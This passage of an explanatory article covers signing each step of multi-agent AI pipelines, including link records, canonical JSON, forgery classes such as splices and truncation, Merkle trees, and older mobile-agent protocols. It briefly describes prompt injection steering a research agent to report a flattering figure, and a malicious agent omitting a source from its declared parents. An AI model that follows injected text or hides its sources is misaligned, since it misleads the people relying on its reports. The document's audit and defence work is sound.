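# Signing each step of a multi-agent pipeline: how to tell which component produced what, and how far to trust it

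## The problem, and the cryptography needed to follow it

A multi-agent AI system splits a job among several programs, and each works on what others have produced. A component is anything that supplies content to the job. An agent is a component in which a language model decides what to do next, including which other programs to call. A tool is a function or service that returns a result when an agent calls it. A resource is content that an agent reads, such as a file, a database record or a web page.

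When the components belong to different organisations, it can be hard to establish afterwards which of them produced a given sentence or number. Signature chains are one proposed remedy. At each step, software issues a signed statement, the link record, which names the producer, fixes the exact output and points back to the record before it. A later reader can then check the origin of each piece of work and the order in which the pieces arose. (The phrase "chain signatures" also names a blockchain product, NEAR's *Chain Signatures*, with which an account on one network signs transactions on others, and which is a different thing.)

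### A supplier report with a false figure

Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to buy castings from a foundry. The manufacturer runs a planner agent and a research agent, and the planner asks the research agent for a report on the foundry. The research agent queries a database tool that a data vendor operates and reads the foundry's own web page for customers. It passes its findings to a reporting firm's writer agent, which writes the final report. The report gives the foundry's on-time delivery rate for last year as 97 per cent, but the true figure is 79 per cent.

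This arrangement is ordinary. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) tested their signing software on a pipeline with the same structure, which ran from planner to researcher to writer, with the writer under a second deployer. A deployer is the organisation or service that hosts an agent and controls its signing key.

The 97 may have come from the vendor's database, or from the foundry's page if the research agent used that instead. Either company's language model may have swapped the digits, or somebody may have altered the number in transit between the companies. The page may also have contained hidden instructions to report a flattering figure. This would be prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document or tool result as though its user had written it.

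Two open protocols would probably carry the traffic. The research agent would reach the database, and perhaps the web page, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol. An MCP server offers tools, which the agent's software invokes by name, and resources, which it reads. Since the July 2026 version, requests no longer depend on a session, so any copy of a server can answer them. The project's release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), also describes a new field that specifies how long clients may reuse a stored copy of a resource. The manufacturer's research agent may therefore be working from a copy of the foundry's page that is minutes or hours old. The project counts close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits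 a month, though downloads are only a loose measure of use.

The hand-off to the reporting firm would go over the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and which joined MCP at the same foundation in August 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), reduces the protocol to four objects: an agent card, which is a file describing what an agent can do and how to reach it; a task, with an identifier and a state; messages; and artifacts, which are the things the task produces. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The manufacturer gets a card, a task identifier and the task's states, but learns nothing about the writer agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Version 1.0, from March 2026, specifies how an operator signs its agent card, but that signature covers only the description of the agent, not the text the agent later delivers. Such hand-offs already happen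 outside laboratories. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which passes long-running tasks over A2A to agents inside apps.

### Why the logs may not settle it

Each organisation keeps logs, and within a single company these often suffice. An engineer at the manufacturer can open the research agent's log, find the database result and compare it with the findings.

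The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the manufacturer's log shows that the research agent sent 79, but the reporting firm's log shows that the writer agent received 97. Each company can edit its own log and has a motive to, so an outsider has no principled way to choose between them. A fault in the logging code could also produce the same disagreement without anyone lying. If the two logs agree, that is some evidence that they are accurate, because the companies' interests are opposed, but it covers only the step between those two companies. Further upstream, the vendor may have logged the query but not the rows it returned, and if the research agent read a stored copy of the foundry's page, the foundry's web server has no record of it.

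Even when everyone acts in good faith, somebody has to fit the logs together. Ghumare reports this as a standing complaint among developers, because a request may pass over A2A to another organisation's agent, which then reaches its tools over MCP through a gateway, and each layer keeps its own records. He advises labelling every log entry with A2A's task and context identifiers. These labels help operators find matching entries, but they don't stop a dishonest operator from rewriting them.

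### Three questions about one number

"Where did the 97 come from?" runs together three questions, and evidence that answers one of them can leave the others untouched.

One question is who released this exact sequence of bytes. The answer might be that the reporting firm's systems sent out a text containing "97 per cent", which can be established whether or not the sentence is true.

The firm's text is presented as the answer to the manufacturer's request. The manufacturer may have authorised the hand-off to this firm. Alternatively, the firm, or a thief with its key, may have seen a record of an earlier request and attached an unwanted report to it. In that case the text would still be the firm's own, but its connection with the manufacturer would be false.

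The third question is whether anyone should believe the content. The first two answers help only indirectly, because the foundry's customer page could be wrong even if the foundry signed it and the manufacturer was entitled to read it.

Liu and Yu build their system around the first two questions and deliberately leave out the third. They point out that an access credential, the usual security device here, does not fully answer even the first two. A token may show that the writer agent had permission to take the task, but it need not be tied to the text the agent later produced. They also acknowledge that if an attacker steers an agent through prompt injection and the deployer's software signs the result, the system will have accurately recorded a bad output. Knowing the source does help a reader decide how far to believe a claim. A delivery figure from the foundry's own marketing, for example,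 deserves some scepticism, but the reader has to judge the foundry's reliability without help from the signature.

### Hashes

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which Liu and Yu's prototype uses, always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same value. Changing 79 to 97 in a forty-page report gives a new value with no visible relation to the old one.

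Two properties make this useful as evidence. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly work backwards from a value *h* to find an input *x* with H(*x*) = *h*. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs *x* and *x′* with H(*x*) = H(*x′*). Collision resistance matters when the author of a document is under suspicion. If the reporting firm could find collisions, it could prepare one version of the report with 79 and another with 97, both with the same hash, and later present whichever suited it.

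A hash depends on the exact bytes of its input, so "97%" and "97 per cent" have different hashes even though they mean the same thing. A hash also hides very little when there are few possible inputs. If the input is only a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, anyone who has the hash can find the input by hashing all 101 candidates and seeing which one matches.

The larger weakness is that anybody can compute a hash, so whoever replaces the report can also replace the hash next to it. Liu and Yu compared several ways of linking records. By their analysis, a design with hashes but no signatures is open to all five classes of forgery they considered, the same as a design with no links between records.

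### Signatures, and codes that only insiders can check

To create digital signatures, the signer first generates a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which it can give to anyone. Signing a message *m* produces a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts or rejects. The usual security requirement is that an attacker who knows *pk* and can get genuine signatures on any messages it likes still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message.

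*Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds non-repudiation, which means that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party. If the reporting firm signs its final text, the manufacturer can take the text and signature to an arbitrator, who can check them with the public key without the firm's help. The firm can still claim that somebody stole its private key, because a signature ties the text to a key, and to the firm only as far as the firm kept control of that key.

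In practice, software signs a short record that contains the hash of the output. In Liu and Yu's design, the runtime, which is the ordinary software that hosts an agent and passes on its output, signs this record, so the language model never handles the key.

The manufacturer cannot clear itself by producing its research findings, signed, with 79 in them, because it holds its own private key and could have written and signed that version after the fact. A signature is therefore much stronger evidence against the signer than in the signer's favour. If the reporting firm produces findings with 97 in them and the manufacturer's signature underneath, that is damaging to the manufacturer, because the firm could not have forged that signature. To clear itself, the manufacturer needs something signed by the firm that establishes what the firm received. This is a good part of the reason for making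 each link record point to the one before.

Records may have to serve as evidence years later, when their signatures may no longer be secure. A large enough quantum computer would break the signature schemes in common use, including Ed25519, which Liu and Yu chose. In August 2024 the US government approved two standards, FIPS 204 and 205, for signature schemes meant to withstand such computers. Liu and Yu treat Ed25519 as replaceable, so a designer worried about this can substitute another scheme.

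A message authentication code (MAC) resembles a signature but takes less computation. The two parties share a secret key *k*, the sender attaches a tag MAC(*k*, *m*) to the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. If the data vendor and the manufacturer share a key, the manufacturer can tell from the tag that the database result came from the vendor, since nobody else has *k* and the manufacturer knows it didn't make the tag itself. But the manufacturer can't use the tag to prove this to anyone else. An arbitrator would need *k* even to check the tag, and would then learn only that one of the two holders of *k* had made it. A MAC may therefore be enough within one company, where the sender and receiver answer to the same people, but it is nearly worthless in a dispute between companies.

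### What an encrypted connection leaves behind

All of this traffic would normally run over TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS already encrypts a connection and detects tampering on it, so what do signatures add?

The introduction to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard for signing individual web messages, explains that TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single connection, while the path from client to application may consist of several. A company often ends the TLS connection at a gateway, which decrypts the message and sends it on over a second connection. If a fault in the reporting firm's gateway turned 79 into 97, TLS would not detect the change, because it happened between the two connections.

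A later reader cannot use the connection's security to prove who wrote the findings. When a connection opens, the server normally signs part of the opening exchange, which proves its identity to the client at that moment. The two ends then derive shared keys that protect everything that follows, so the findings have the same kind of protection as a message authentication code provides. If the manufacturer recorded the entire session and gave it to an arbitrator along with the keys, the arbitrator could not determine who wrote the messages, because anyone with those keys could have composed them.

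### Whose key is it?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key made it. Anyone can generate a key pair and label it with the reporting firm's name, so the verifier (whoever checks the records, during the task or after it) needs evidence that the key belongs to the firm.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The signer is usually a certificate authority, an organisation whose business is checking such claims. The authority's own key may depend on a further certificate from somebody else. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a key that the verifier accepts in advance without needing another certificate. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trust anchors. An auditor of the foundry report would use the reporting firm's key to check the signature on the text, use the authority's key to check the firm's certificate,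 and find the authority's key already on the list.

This sequence of certificates is also a chain, and it is easy to confuse with a signature chain. A certificate chain links a key to a name the verifier can accept, while a signature chain links each piece of work to the work before it.

Liu and Yu use a key registry instead of certificates. The verifier keeps this list of accepted public keys and the deployers they stand for, which Liu and Yu compare to the trust store in TLS. Every entry is in effect a trust anchor, so it matters who controls the list. If deployers could enrol themselves, an impostor's entry would look just like a legitimate one, and Liu and Yu say their protocol does not protect such an open system. Confirming who a deployer is also doesn't show that it can be trusted. For signed agent cards, Ghumare tells developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately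 whether they want to give work to the organisation behind the key.

### Merkle trees

Sometimes a company wants to prove one step without disclosing the others. Suppose the job has left four records: the planner's request *r*₁, the database result *r*₂, the web document *r*₃ and the research findings *r*₄. Hash each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₄. Then hash them in pairs, and hash the results together:

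*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), root = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

where ‖ means writing one value after the other. This is a Merkle tree, and a single signature on the root commits the signer to all four records. To show an outsider that the database returned 79, the manufacturer hands over *r*₂, *h*₁, *h*₃₄ and the signed root. The outsider computes *h*₂, then *h*₁₂, then the root, and compares. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so that a million records need about twenty.

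A Merkle tree saves no work if the verifier reads every record anyway. Liu and Yu compared a Merkle variant with a plain list in which each signed record contains the hash of the previous one. Their verifier always checks the whole path, and in that setting the tree gave no extra protection against someone who had stolen a deployer's key. At a depth of five steps, it raised the average time for checking the links from 24.3 to 72.7 microseconds. They did not measure proofs of a single step, where the tree should do well, so the comparison slightly favors the list. Both times are tiny compared with the roughly 681 milliseconds the language model took to write its output when they ran a live version with A2A and MCP.

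## How a step is signed and tied to the one before

The foundry job would have at least three link records, one each for the planner's request, the research findings and the final report. Liu and Yu write their link records in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The fields included in each record mostly determine what a signature chain can prove.

### Inside a link record

The producer fields give the deployer's name, an identifier for the agent system and another for the particular running copy. The runtime fills in these and every other signed field. A prompt injection can therefore change what the research agent writes, but it can't make the manufacturer's runtime sign under another company's name. A key identifier, computed from the public key, is sent alongside the record so the verifier can find the right entry in its registry.

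The output hash is the SHA-256 hash of the exact bytes that the runtime released; the text itself is sent separately. A second hash covers the previous step's record. The declared depth gives the record's position in the chain, so a verifier who receives only two records, the last at depth 3, knows that at least one record is missing.

Each record has a time of issue and an expiry time. A short life limits what anyone can do with a copied record. *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF that expired in August 2026, recommends five to fifteen minutes for a similar kind of record. An auditor who opens the records a year later will find that all of them have expired, and so has to check whether each one was still valid when the next company accepted it. This requires independent evidence of when the company accepted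 the record. The time of issue doesn't provide that evidence, because it comes from the signer's own clock.

The nonce is a random 128-bit number that the runtime uses once. Without it, somebody could save the signed findings and present them again as the answer to a second request. The verifier keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and rejects repeats. In Liu and Yu's prototype, this list belongs to a single verifier, so another customer might still accept a copy that the manufacturer would reject. Nennemann adds an audience field that names the intended recipients, and any other recipient must refuse the record.

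The scope label records whether the signed bytes are a whole session, one turn, one tool call or a certain number of tokens. The output hash identifies the bytes but does not show whether they are the complete answer or a fragment of it.

Finally, the deployer signs the complete record, so the signature becomes invalid if an attacker extends the expiry time, replaces the nonce, or changes the output hash.

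### Giving each record a single byte form

A program can write the same JSON record in many ways, for example by reordering the fields, adding spaces, or writing 97 as 97.0 or 9.7e1. Each form has a different hash, so a signature on one will fail on another. The signer and the verifier therefore need a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each record exactly one byte form.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a rule for JSON. The encoder removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, and writes each number in one prescribed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. It must reject records in which a field name occurs twice. It keeps lists in their original order, because the order may matter, and leaves text unchanged, so an "ü" stored as one character remains different from an "ü" stored as a "u" plus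 two dots.

To sign a record, the runtime computes its canonical form, signs that form, and adds the signature to the record as a field. The verifier removes the signature, recomputes the canonical form of the rest, and checks the signature against it. The record can stay in ordinary readable JSON between signing and verification.

JCS treats numbers as double-precision floating-point values, which can't hold very long integers exactly. A present-day timestamp in nanoseconds has nineteen digits and would be rounded to a multiple of 256 nanoseconds, so the designer has to store it as text. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), which signs the entries in an agent's long-term memory, uses nanosecond timestamps. For signing, it uses a canonical form of CBOR, a binary format, instead of JSON.

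Ouyang and Hou also explain that a loose encoding is dangerous as well as inconvenient, because two different entries could have the same signature. For example, if a program signed the depth and the next field joined without a separator, depth 1 followed by 23 and depth 12 followed by 3 would both become 123, and a signature on one would be valid on the other.

I expect false alarms between honest companies to happen more often. Liu and Yu's prototype sorts the fields and removes spaces much as JCS does, but it writes characters outside the basic English set as escape codes, whereas JCS writes them directly. If the foundry's name contained an "ü", the prototype and a JCS program would hash the same record to different values, and one company would accuse the other of tampering. Liu and Yu acknowledge that their encoder works only within the prototype and is not a full implementation of JCS.

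Another option is to encode the data once and never re-encode it. Nennemann's records are sent as a block of encoded text, and the signature covers that exact block. The drawback is that the data is no longer sent as an ordinary JSON object. Rundgren and colleagues see keeping data in that form as the main advantage of JCS, because it can simplify system design, documentation and logging. Neither method guarantees that two programs will interpret the same bytes in the same way.

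### Three links and the verifier's checks

Liu and Yu's simplest chain, which they call a signed linked list, adds one field to each record:

prev_hash = SHA-256(canonical form of the parent record)

Each record after the first contains its parent's hash, so the hash stored in the third record depends on every byte of the first two. A runtime can't compute the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet, so the chain also shows that each parent came before its child, even if the clocks were wrong.

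For the foundry job, let *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ be the three texts, *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ their link records, and C(*R*) the canonical form of a record. This notation does not yet cover the tool or the web page.

| Field | *R*₁ (request) | *R*₂ (findings) | *R*₃ (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | manufacturer, planner | manufacturer, researcher | reporting firm, writer |
| Output hash | SHA-256(*T*₁) | SHA-256(*T*₂) | SHA-256(*T*₃) |
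| prev_hash | none | SHA-256(C(*R*₁)) | SHA-256(C(*R*₂)) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Issued / expires | 10:00 / 10:15 | 10:02 / 10:17 | 10:05 / 10:20 |
| Nonce | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ |
| Scope | one turn | one turn | one turn |
| Signed with the key of | manufacturer | manufacturer | reporting firm |

A verifier who holds the three records and the three texts proceeds as follows:

1. Parse every record, and reject the chain if a field is missing, malformed or present twice.
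2. Look up each deployer in the key registry. Check that the key identifier matches the registered key and that the key is not on the list of revoked ones.
3. Take the signature out of each record, compute the canonical form of the rest, and verify the signature on it.
4. Check that each record arrived between its time of issue and its expiry, allowing for clocks that disagree. Nennemann suggests a tolerance of 30 seconds.
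5. Check that no nonce occurs twice in the chain or appears on the list of nonces already seen.
6. Hash each text exactly as received, and compare the result with the output hash in its record.
7. For every record after the first, hash the canonical form of the record before it and compare the result with prev_hash.
8. Check that the depths rise by one and that the last depth equals the number of records.

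The verifier accepts the chain only if every check passes. Most checks come from Liu and Yu. The order follows Nennemann, who advises verifying signatures before ancestry so that an attacker can't waste the verifier's time with long unsigned chains.

An attacker could change one byte of the findings, turning the "7" of 79 (hexadecimal 37) into a "9" (hexadecimal 39), so that *T*₂ gives the delivery rate as 99 per cent. If the attacker changes only the text, step 6 fails at *R*₂. All three signatures still verify, because they cover the recorded hash of the text, which hasn't changed.

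A more careful attacker also puts the new hash into *R*₂. Step 6 then passes, but step 3 fails, because the altered record no longer matches the manufacturer's signature. Step 7 fails as well, at *R*₃.

The manufacturer can go further than an outsider because it has its own key. It can write 99, compute the new hash and sign a fresh *R*₂, which passes the first six steps. Step 7 still fails because *R*₃ contains the hash of the old *R*₂, and the manufacturer can't change that hash without invalidating the reporting firm's signature.

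This gives the manufacturer the evidence it lacked in the original dispute, where the findings had 79 and the report had 97. It can produce *T*₂ and *R*₂ and point out that the firm signed the hash of exactly this record. The firm can't credibly claim that it received a record for findings with 97 in them. It could still say that the text arrived damaged and that it never compared the text with the record. That is a poor excuse, but it shows why recipients should run the checks before they start work. Nennemann requires that an agent not act on a request if verification fails.

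The last record lacks this protection. The reporting firm can revise its report and sign a new *R*₃, and the chain will still verify. Before the firm signed *R*₃, the manufacturer could likewise have replaced *R*₁ and *R*₂ together. Liu and Yu find that all their designs accept a chain in which the holder of a deployer's key has replaced the whole run of that deployer's records at the end.

Someone has to hold both versions to catch this. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a protocol through which privately owned agents exchange context, has each author number its records in sequence. Two different records with the same author and number prove that the author signed both, and other agents then blacklist it. A firm will escape this if the people who see the different versions never compare them.

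### Which edits each design lets through

Liu and Yu arrive at the linked list by comparing it with weaker designs under fixed assumptions about the attacker. They assume only that the deployer's runtime signs the bytes it releases, the private key stays secret, the registry admits only authorised deployers, and the verifier runs its checks correctly. The attacker may control the agents, the tool responses, the network and the documents that the verifier receives, and may know the verifier's source code. The attacker wants the verifier to accept a false history of the job, perhaps to shift the blame to another deployer or to slow down an investigation.

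They consider five edits to a chain. In the foundry job these might look as follows:

- **Orphan insertion** adds a record for a step that has no genuine place in the job, such as a fact-check of the delivery figure that never happened.
- **A splice** removes the research findings and joins the final report directly to the planner's request.
- **A transplant** moves a record from one chain to another, for instance last year's findings about the same foundry.
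- **Revision of an ancestor** changes the findings after the report already builds on them.
- **Unauthorised extra children** are further records attached to a genuine parent, such as a second report that nobody ordered.

The outcomes below assume that nobody has stolen a key.

| Edit | No chain | Unsigned hashes | Separate signatures | Signed linked list | Merkle variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
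| Orphan insertion | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Splice | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Transplant | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Revision of an ancestor | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Extra children | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected only with a signed limit and a counter | rejected only with a signed limit and a counter |

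Without a hash chain, there is nothing to check, and a chain of unsigned hashes is no better, because an attacker who changes the findings can recompute every later hash to match. *QCIVET* (2026), which uses hash chains to audit quantum computing pipelines, addresses this by anchoring the chain to an outside record, such as a public log or a timestamping service, which the attacker would also have to change.

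One signature at the end can also do this if a single organisation keeps the log. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a server signs the opening entry of an agent's session, hashes each later entry together with the link before it, and then signs only the final link. Deleting, inserting or moving an entry changes every link after it, so the final signature no longer matches. This takes little computation, but trust in the whole log then depends on one server. The manufacturer and the reporting firm would have to agree on whose server to use.

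With separate signatures, each deployer signs its own record, which contains nothing about the records before or after it. An outsider can no longer invent or change a record, but a splice still works because it does neither. After the attacker removes the findings, the signatures on the planner's request and the final report are still valid, and no signed field shows that there was once a record between them.

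Liu and Yu don't explain why separate signatures should stop a transplant, and I doubt that entry in their comparison. A record copied whole from last year's job still has a valid signature. The verifier could reject it only if a signed field tied it to that job, or if an expiry date or nonce showed that it was old. The entry for revised ancestors also needs a qualification. An outsider can't re-sign the findings, but the manufacturer can, and with separate signatures no other record would conflict with the new version.

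The signed linked list stops the splice because the final report's record contains the hash of the findings' record. If the attacker removes the findings, that hash doesn't match the planner's request, and changing the hash invalidates the reporting firm's signature. A record transplanted from another job is also detectable, since its prev_hash is the hash of a parent in that job.

Extra children are harder to detect because each one is correct on its own. The parent has to sign a limit on how many children it may have, and the verifier has to count them. The count is reliable only if the verifier sees every child. If the limit is one and two auditors each see a different one of two reports, both will find the limit respected. A linked list also doesn't require the parent's consent. Anyone with a registered deployer's key can sign a record that points to a parent record they have seen, which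 is why Liu and Yu's third design also requires the parent's signature.

### What a Merkle tree adds

In the Merkle variant, each record contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the records so far:

merkle_root = MerkleRoot(*v*₀, …, *v*ₖ)

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the data vendor's result was the third. If the records form a linked list, the manufacturer has to hand over nearly all of them to prove that the result belongs to the last record's history, because each prev_hash covers a complete record. If the last record contains a Merkle root, the manufacturer hands over the vendor's record and about ten hashes, which total some 320 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs 3 kilobytes of proof.

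The short proof shows that a record is in the history, but it doesn't reveal the other records, so it can't show that a presented path is complete. Liu and Yu's verifier therefore reads the whole path even in the Merkle variant. The tree doesn't help against a stolen key either, because the thief can compute a new root as easily as a new prev_hash.

A log can combine a hash chain with Merkle trees. *Janus* (2026), a logging system for agents, chains its records by hash and also groups them into segments. It signs each segment once, and the signature covers the segment's Merkle root, number of records and range of sequence numbers. An auditor can follow the chain or check a single event against its segment.

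Wang and colleagues apply the tree inside a single record, with each field as a leaf. An agent can then prove one field, such as its public key, without revealing the rest of the record. However, the proof includes the hashes of neighbouring fields, so the recipient can guess a field with few possible values from its hash unless the designer mixes a random value into each leaf.

### When the work branches and merges

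The three-link example left out two of the research agent's sources. The findings depend on the planner's request, the database result and perhaps the foundry's web page. With a single prev_hash, the manufacturer would have to choose one of them as the parent.

Some models have this restriction. In *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026), every event in an agent's history has exactly one path back to the start, so an event can set off several others, but the resulting branches can't rejoin. In practice, parallel branches often do rejoin. When this happens in the software described in *WorkflowOps* (2026), it places the incoming messages one after the other, labels each with its source, and gives the result to the next agent as a single input.

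A record for such a step needs a list of parent hashes. Wang and colleagues sort the list before signing. Without sorting, two programs that listed the same parents in different orders would get different hashes, because an encoding like JCS preserves list order. The verifier then repeats step 7 for each parent and works back along every branch. The linked records form a directed acyclic graph, in which links run in one direction and never form a loop.

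The depth check also needs to be redefined. Liu and Yu's verifier compares the declared depth with the number of records it received. Where branches merge, there may be more records than steps on the longest path. A designer would probably have to sign both the record count and the length of the longest path, or the number of distinct ancestors.

Nennemann's records list their parents by identifier instead of by hash. The identifiers are random and don't depend on the contents, so the link is only as reliable as the store in which the verifier looks them up. The verifier must confirm that every parent exists, that no identifier occurs twice, and that following the parents never leads back to the starting record. Hashes make the last check unnecessary, because a loop would require two records that each contained the other's hash, and nobody can feasibly construct those. To stop attackers from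 submitting enormous graphs, Nennemann suggests limits of 256 parents per record and 10,000 ancestors per check.

The designs also differ in what they count as a parent. In AEP, a new record points to the latest records in the author's copy of the log, which shows what the author had received but not what it used. Ouyang and Hou count every stored entry that was in the model's context when it wrote the new one. In Nennemann's draft, agents declare the tasks they depended on, and Nennemann warns that a malicious agent can leave some out. If the research agent took the 97 from the customer page and omitted that page from its list, every hash and signature would still verify.

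Ouyang and Hou reduce this risk by having their software fill in the parents by default from the agent's most recent retrieval, so the agent doesn't have to declare them. This covers only material that passed through the retrieval software. They also sign a hash of the model's prompt, and Nennemann includes an optional field for a hash of the input. At a merge, this hash won't match any parent's output hash, because the input combines several outputs. To check it against the parents, the verifier has to combine their texts in exactly the same way, including the labels.

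### What Liu and Yu built and tested

In Liu and Yu's record format, a runtime can label its output as a session, a tool call or a run of tokens, but their prototype has no session identifiers and doesn't number tool calls or the pieces of a stream. If the writer agent delivered the foundry report in forty pieces, each with its own record and all attached to the same parent, the verifier could establish that each piece was genuine. But somebody could swap two pieces, or insert one from another session, without failing any check. Liu and Yu state that a deployment must add signed session and sequence fields to support any claim about order.

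They tested what they had built on 27,000 invalid presentations, and the verifier accepted none. Of these, 15,000 came from a test of ancestry alone, which applied each of the five edits 1,000 times to each of three designs (the linked list, the Merkle variant and the co-signed design). The other 12,000 came from a second test, which repeated the first four edits with the checks on signatures, output hashes, expiry and nonces switched on. The experiment stopped if the verifier crashed, so a crash could not be counted as a rejection.

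These results are evidence about the code. If SHA-256 and Ed25519 are sound, an invalid chain can get through only if the programmer has left out a check or written it wrongly. The tests found no such mistakes. They did not include attacks on the hash function or the signature scheme, for which 27,000 attempts would be negligible anyway. Liu and Yu also calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true acceptance rate for each combination of design and edit is at most 0.38 per cent. They acknowledge that this bound covers only the five kinds of edit they generated.

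The test suite for Janus carries out each tampering attack and also kills the program that writes the log at every stage of its work, to check whether a crash leaves the evidence in a bad state. A runtime that stops after releasing a text but before signing its record would leave a gap that looks much like tampering.

Signing and verifying the steps takes little time. Liu and Yu added the linked list to a pipeline in LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a graph of steps, and ran it 1,000 times after 100 warm-up runs. Signing took an average of 0.171 milliseconds per node, or 0.512 milliseconds for the planner, researcher and writer together. Verifying the three-node chain took 0.832 milliseconds. The nodes returned fixed texts without calling a language model, so these figures cover only signing and verifying.

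The live test, which used a model, A2A and MCP, is harder to interpret. Over 30 tasks per condition, the average task took 770.8 milliseconds without evidence and 826.2 with the linked list, a far larger difference than we would expect from the LangGraph figures. But the co-signed design, which does more work, averaged 813.1. Most of the difference is therefore probably random variation between runs, and the LangGraph figures are a better estimate of the time signing adds.

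Even the simplest form of signing, a cryptographic signature on each request, was rare in 2025. The 2025 AI Agent Index found it in only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, according to *HDP* (2026), which proposes a signed record of human delegation.

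## Missing links and how to detect them

Suppose the reporting firm notices its mistake an hour after delivering the foundry report and sends the manufacturer a correction giving the delivery rate as 79 per cent. The correction has its own link record, *R*₄, which has depth 4 and contains the hash of *R*₃. By then, a purchasing manager at the manufacturer has approved the foundry. When an auditor asks for the records, the manager hands over *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ but withholds *R*₄.

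All eight checks pass. The manager didn't need anyone's key, because every record the auditor sees is unchanged since it was signed. Each record is tied to the one before it but not to any that come later, so a valid chain stays valid after someone removes records from its end, which is called truncation.

### What the signed depth can show

Liu and Yu list truncation among the threats their design covers, and they rely on the signed depth to detect it. Their verifier rejects a chain if the number of records differs from the depth in the last one. This works when ancestors are missing. If the manager had handed over only *R*₂ and *R*₃, the auditor would have had two records but a depth of 3 in the last one. The hash in *R*₂ would also have pointed to a missing record, so the depth check partly duplicates the hash check, though the auditor can also use the depth to see how many records to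 ask for.

The check can't detect records removed from the end of a chain, because the last remaining record was the last one when its deployer signed it. *R*₃ has depth 3, which matches the three records the auditor holds. Liu and Yu's prototype has no separate identifier for a chain. They define a chain as the path somebody presents, from the first record to the last, so *R*₁ to *R*₃ counts as a complete chain.

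The auditor can detect the loss only if they know from another source that a fourth record existed. For instance, an auditor who had received the text of the correction would notice that no record matched it. Truncation is therefore most useful against a verifier who hasn't seen the missing outputs. The early research on truncation was about buyers requesting quotes, who are in this position.

### Programs that went shopping

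In the late 1990s, several groups worked on mobile agents, programs that move from one computer to another and carry their data with them. The AI agents in the foundry job stay on their deployers' machines and exchange messages, but the records travel in much the same way.

Suen (2003), in *Mobile Agent Protection with Data Encapsulation and Execution Tracing*, gives the example of Alice, who wants to fly from Los Angeles to Chicago. Her agent visits five airlines, which offer $245, $259, $226, $300 and $240, and then returns to her. Each airline's computer runs the agent during its visit and can access everything it carries, including any earlier offers.

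In 1997, Bennet Yee proposed a defence called the partial result authentication code. The agent sets out with a list of secret keys, or a function that generates them, and Alice keeps a copy. At each airline, the agent uses one key to protect the offer and then destroys that key. But the airline runs the agent, so it can copy the key before the agent destroys it. If the agent later returns to that airline or visits one of its partners, the airline, or the two working together, can change an earlier offer or a series of them without Alice noticing.

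Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, published a family of protocols, some of which use signatures. In the one that Suen describes, the airlines build the chain as follows:

*H*₀ = h(*r*₀, *P*₁), *H*ᵢ = h(*O*ᵢ₋₁, *P*ᵢ₊₁)

*O*ᵢ = Sigᵢ(Enc(*o*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), *H*ᵢ)

Here *o*ᵢ is the offer of airline *i*, *r*ᵢ is a random number, *P*ᵢ₊₁ identifies the next airline, and Enc encrypts with Alice's public key. *O*ᵢ is the sealed offer that the agent carries away. Alice starts the chain with a dummy offer, *O*₀.

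Each airline signs a hash that covers the previous sealed offer and the name of the next airline. Liu and Yu's linked list leaves out the next airline's name. Including it lets Alice detect a simple truncation. If a thief cuts the chain after the second offer, she can see that airline 2 sent the agent on to airline 3, but she has nothing from airline 3. The last link in a complete chain names Alice.

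### How two airlines can remove the offers between them

Two cooperating hosts can discard everything the agent collected between its visits to them, even under the protocols that Karjoth and colleagues claimed resisted truncation. In Alice's case, for example, airlines 2 and 5 could do this.

| Airline | Offer | Next stop it signed | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $245 | airline 2 | unchanged |
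| 2 | $259 | airline 3 | signed again, with airline 5 as next stop |
| 3 | $226 | airline 4 | gone |
| 4 | $300 | airline 5 | gone |
| 5 | $240 | Alice | attached to airline 2's new link |

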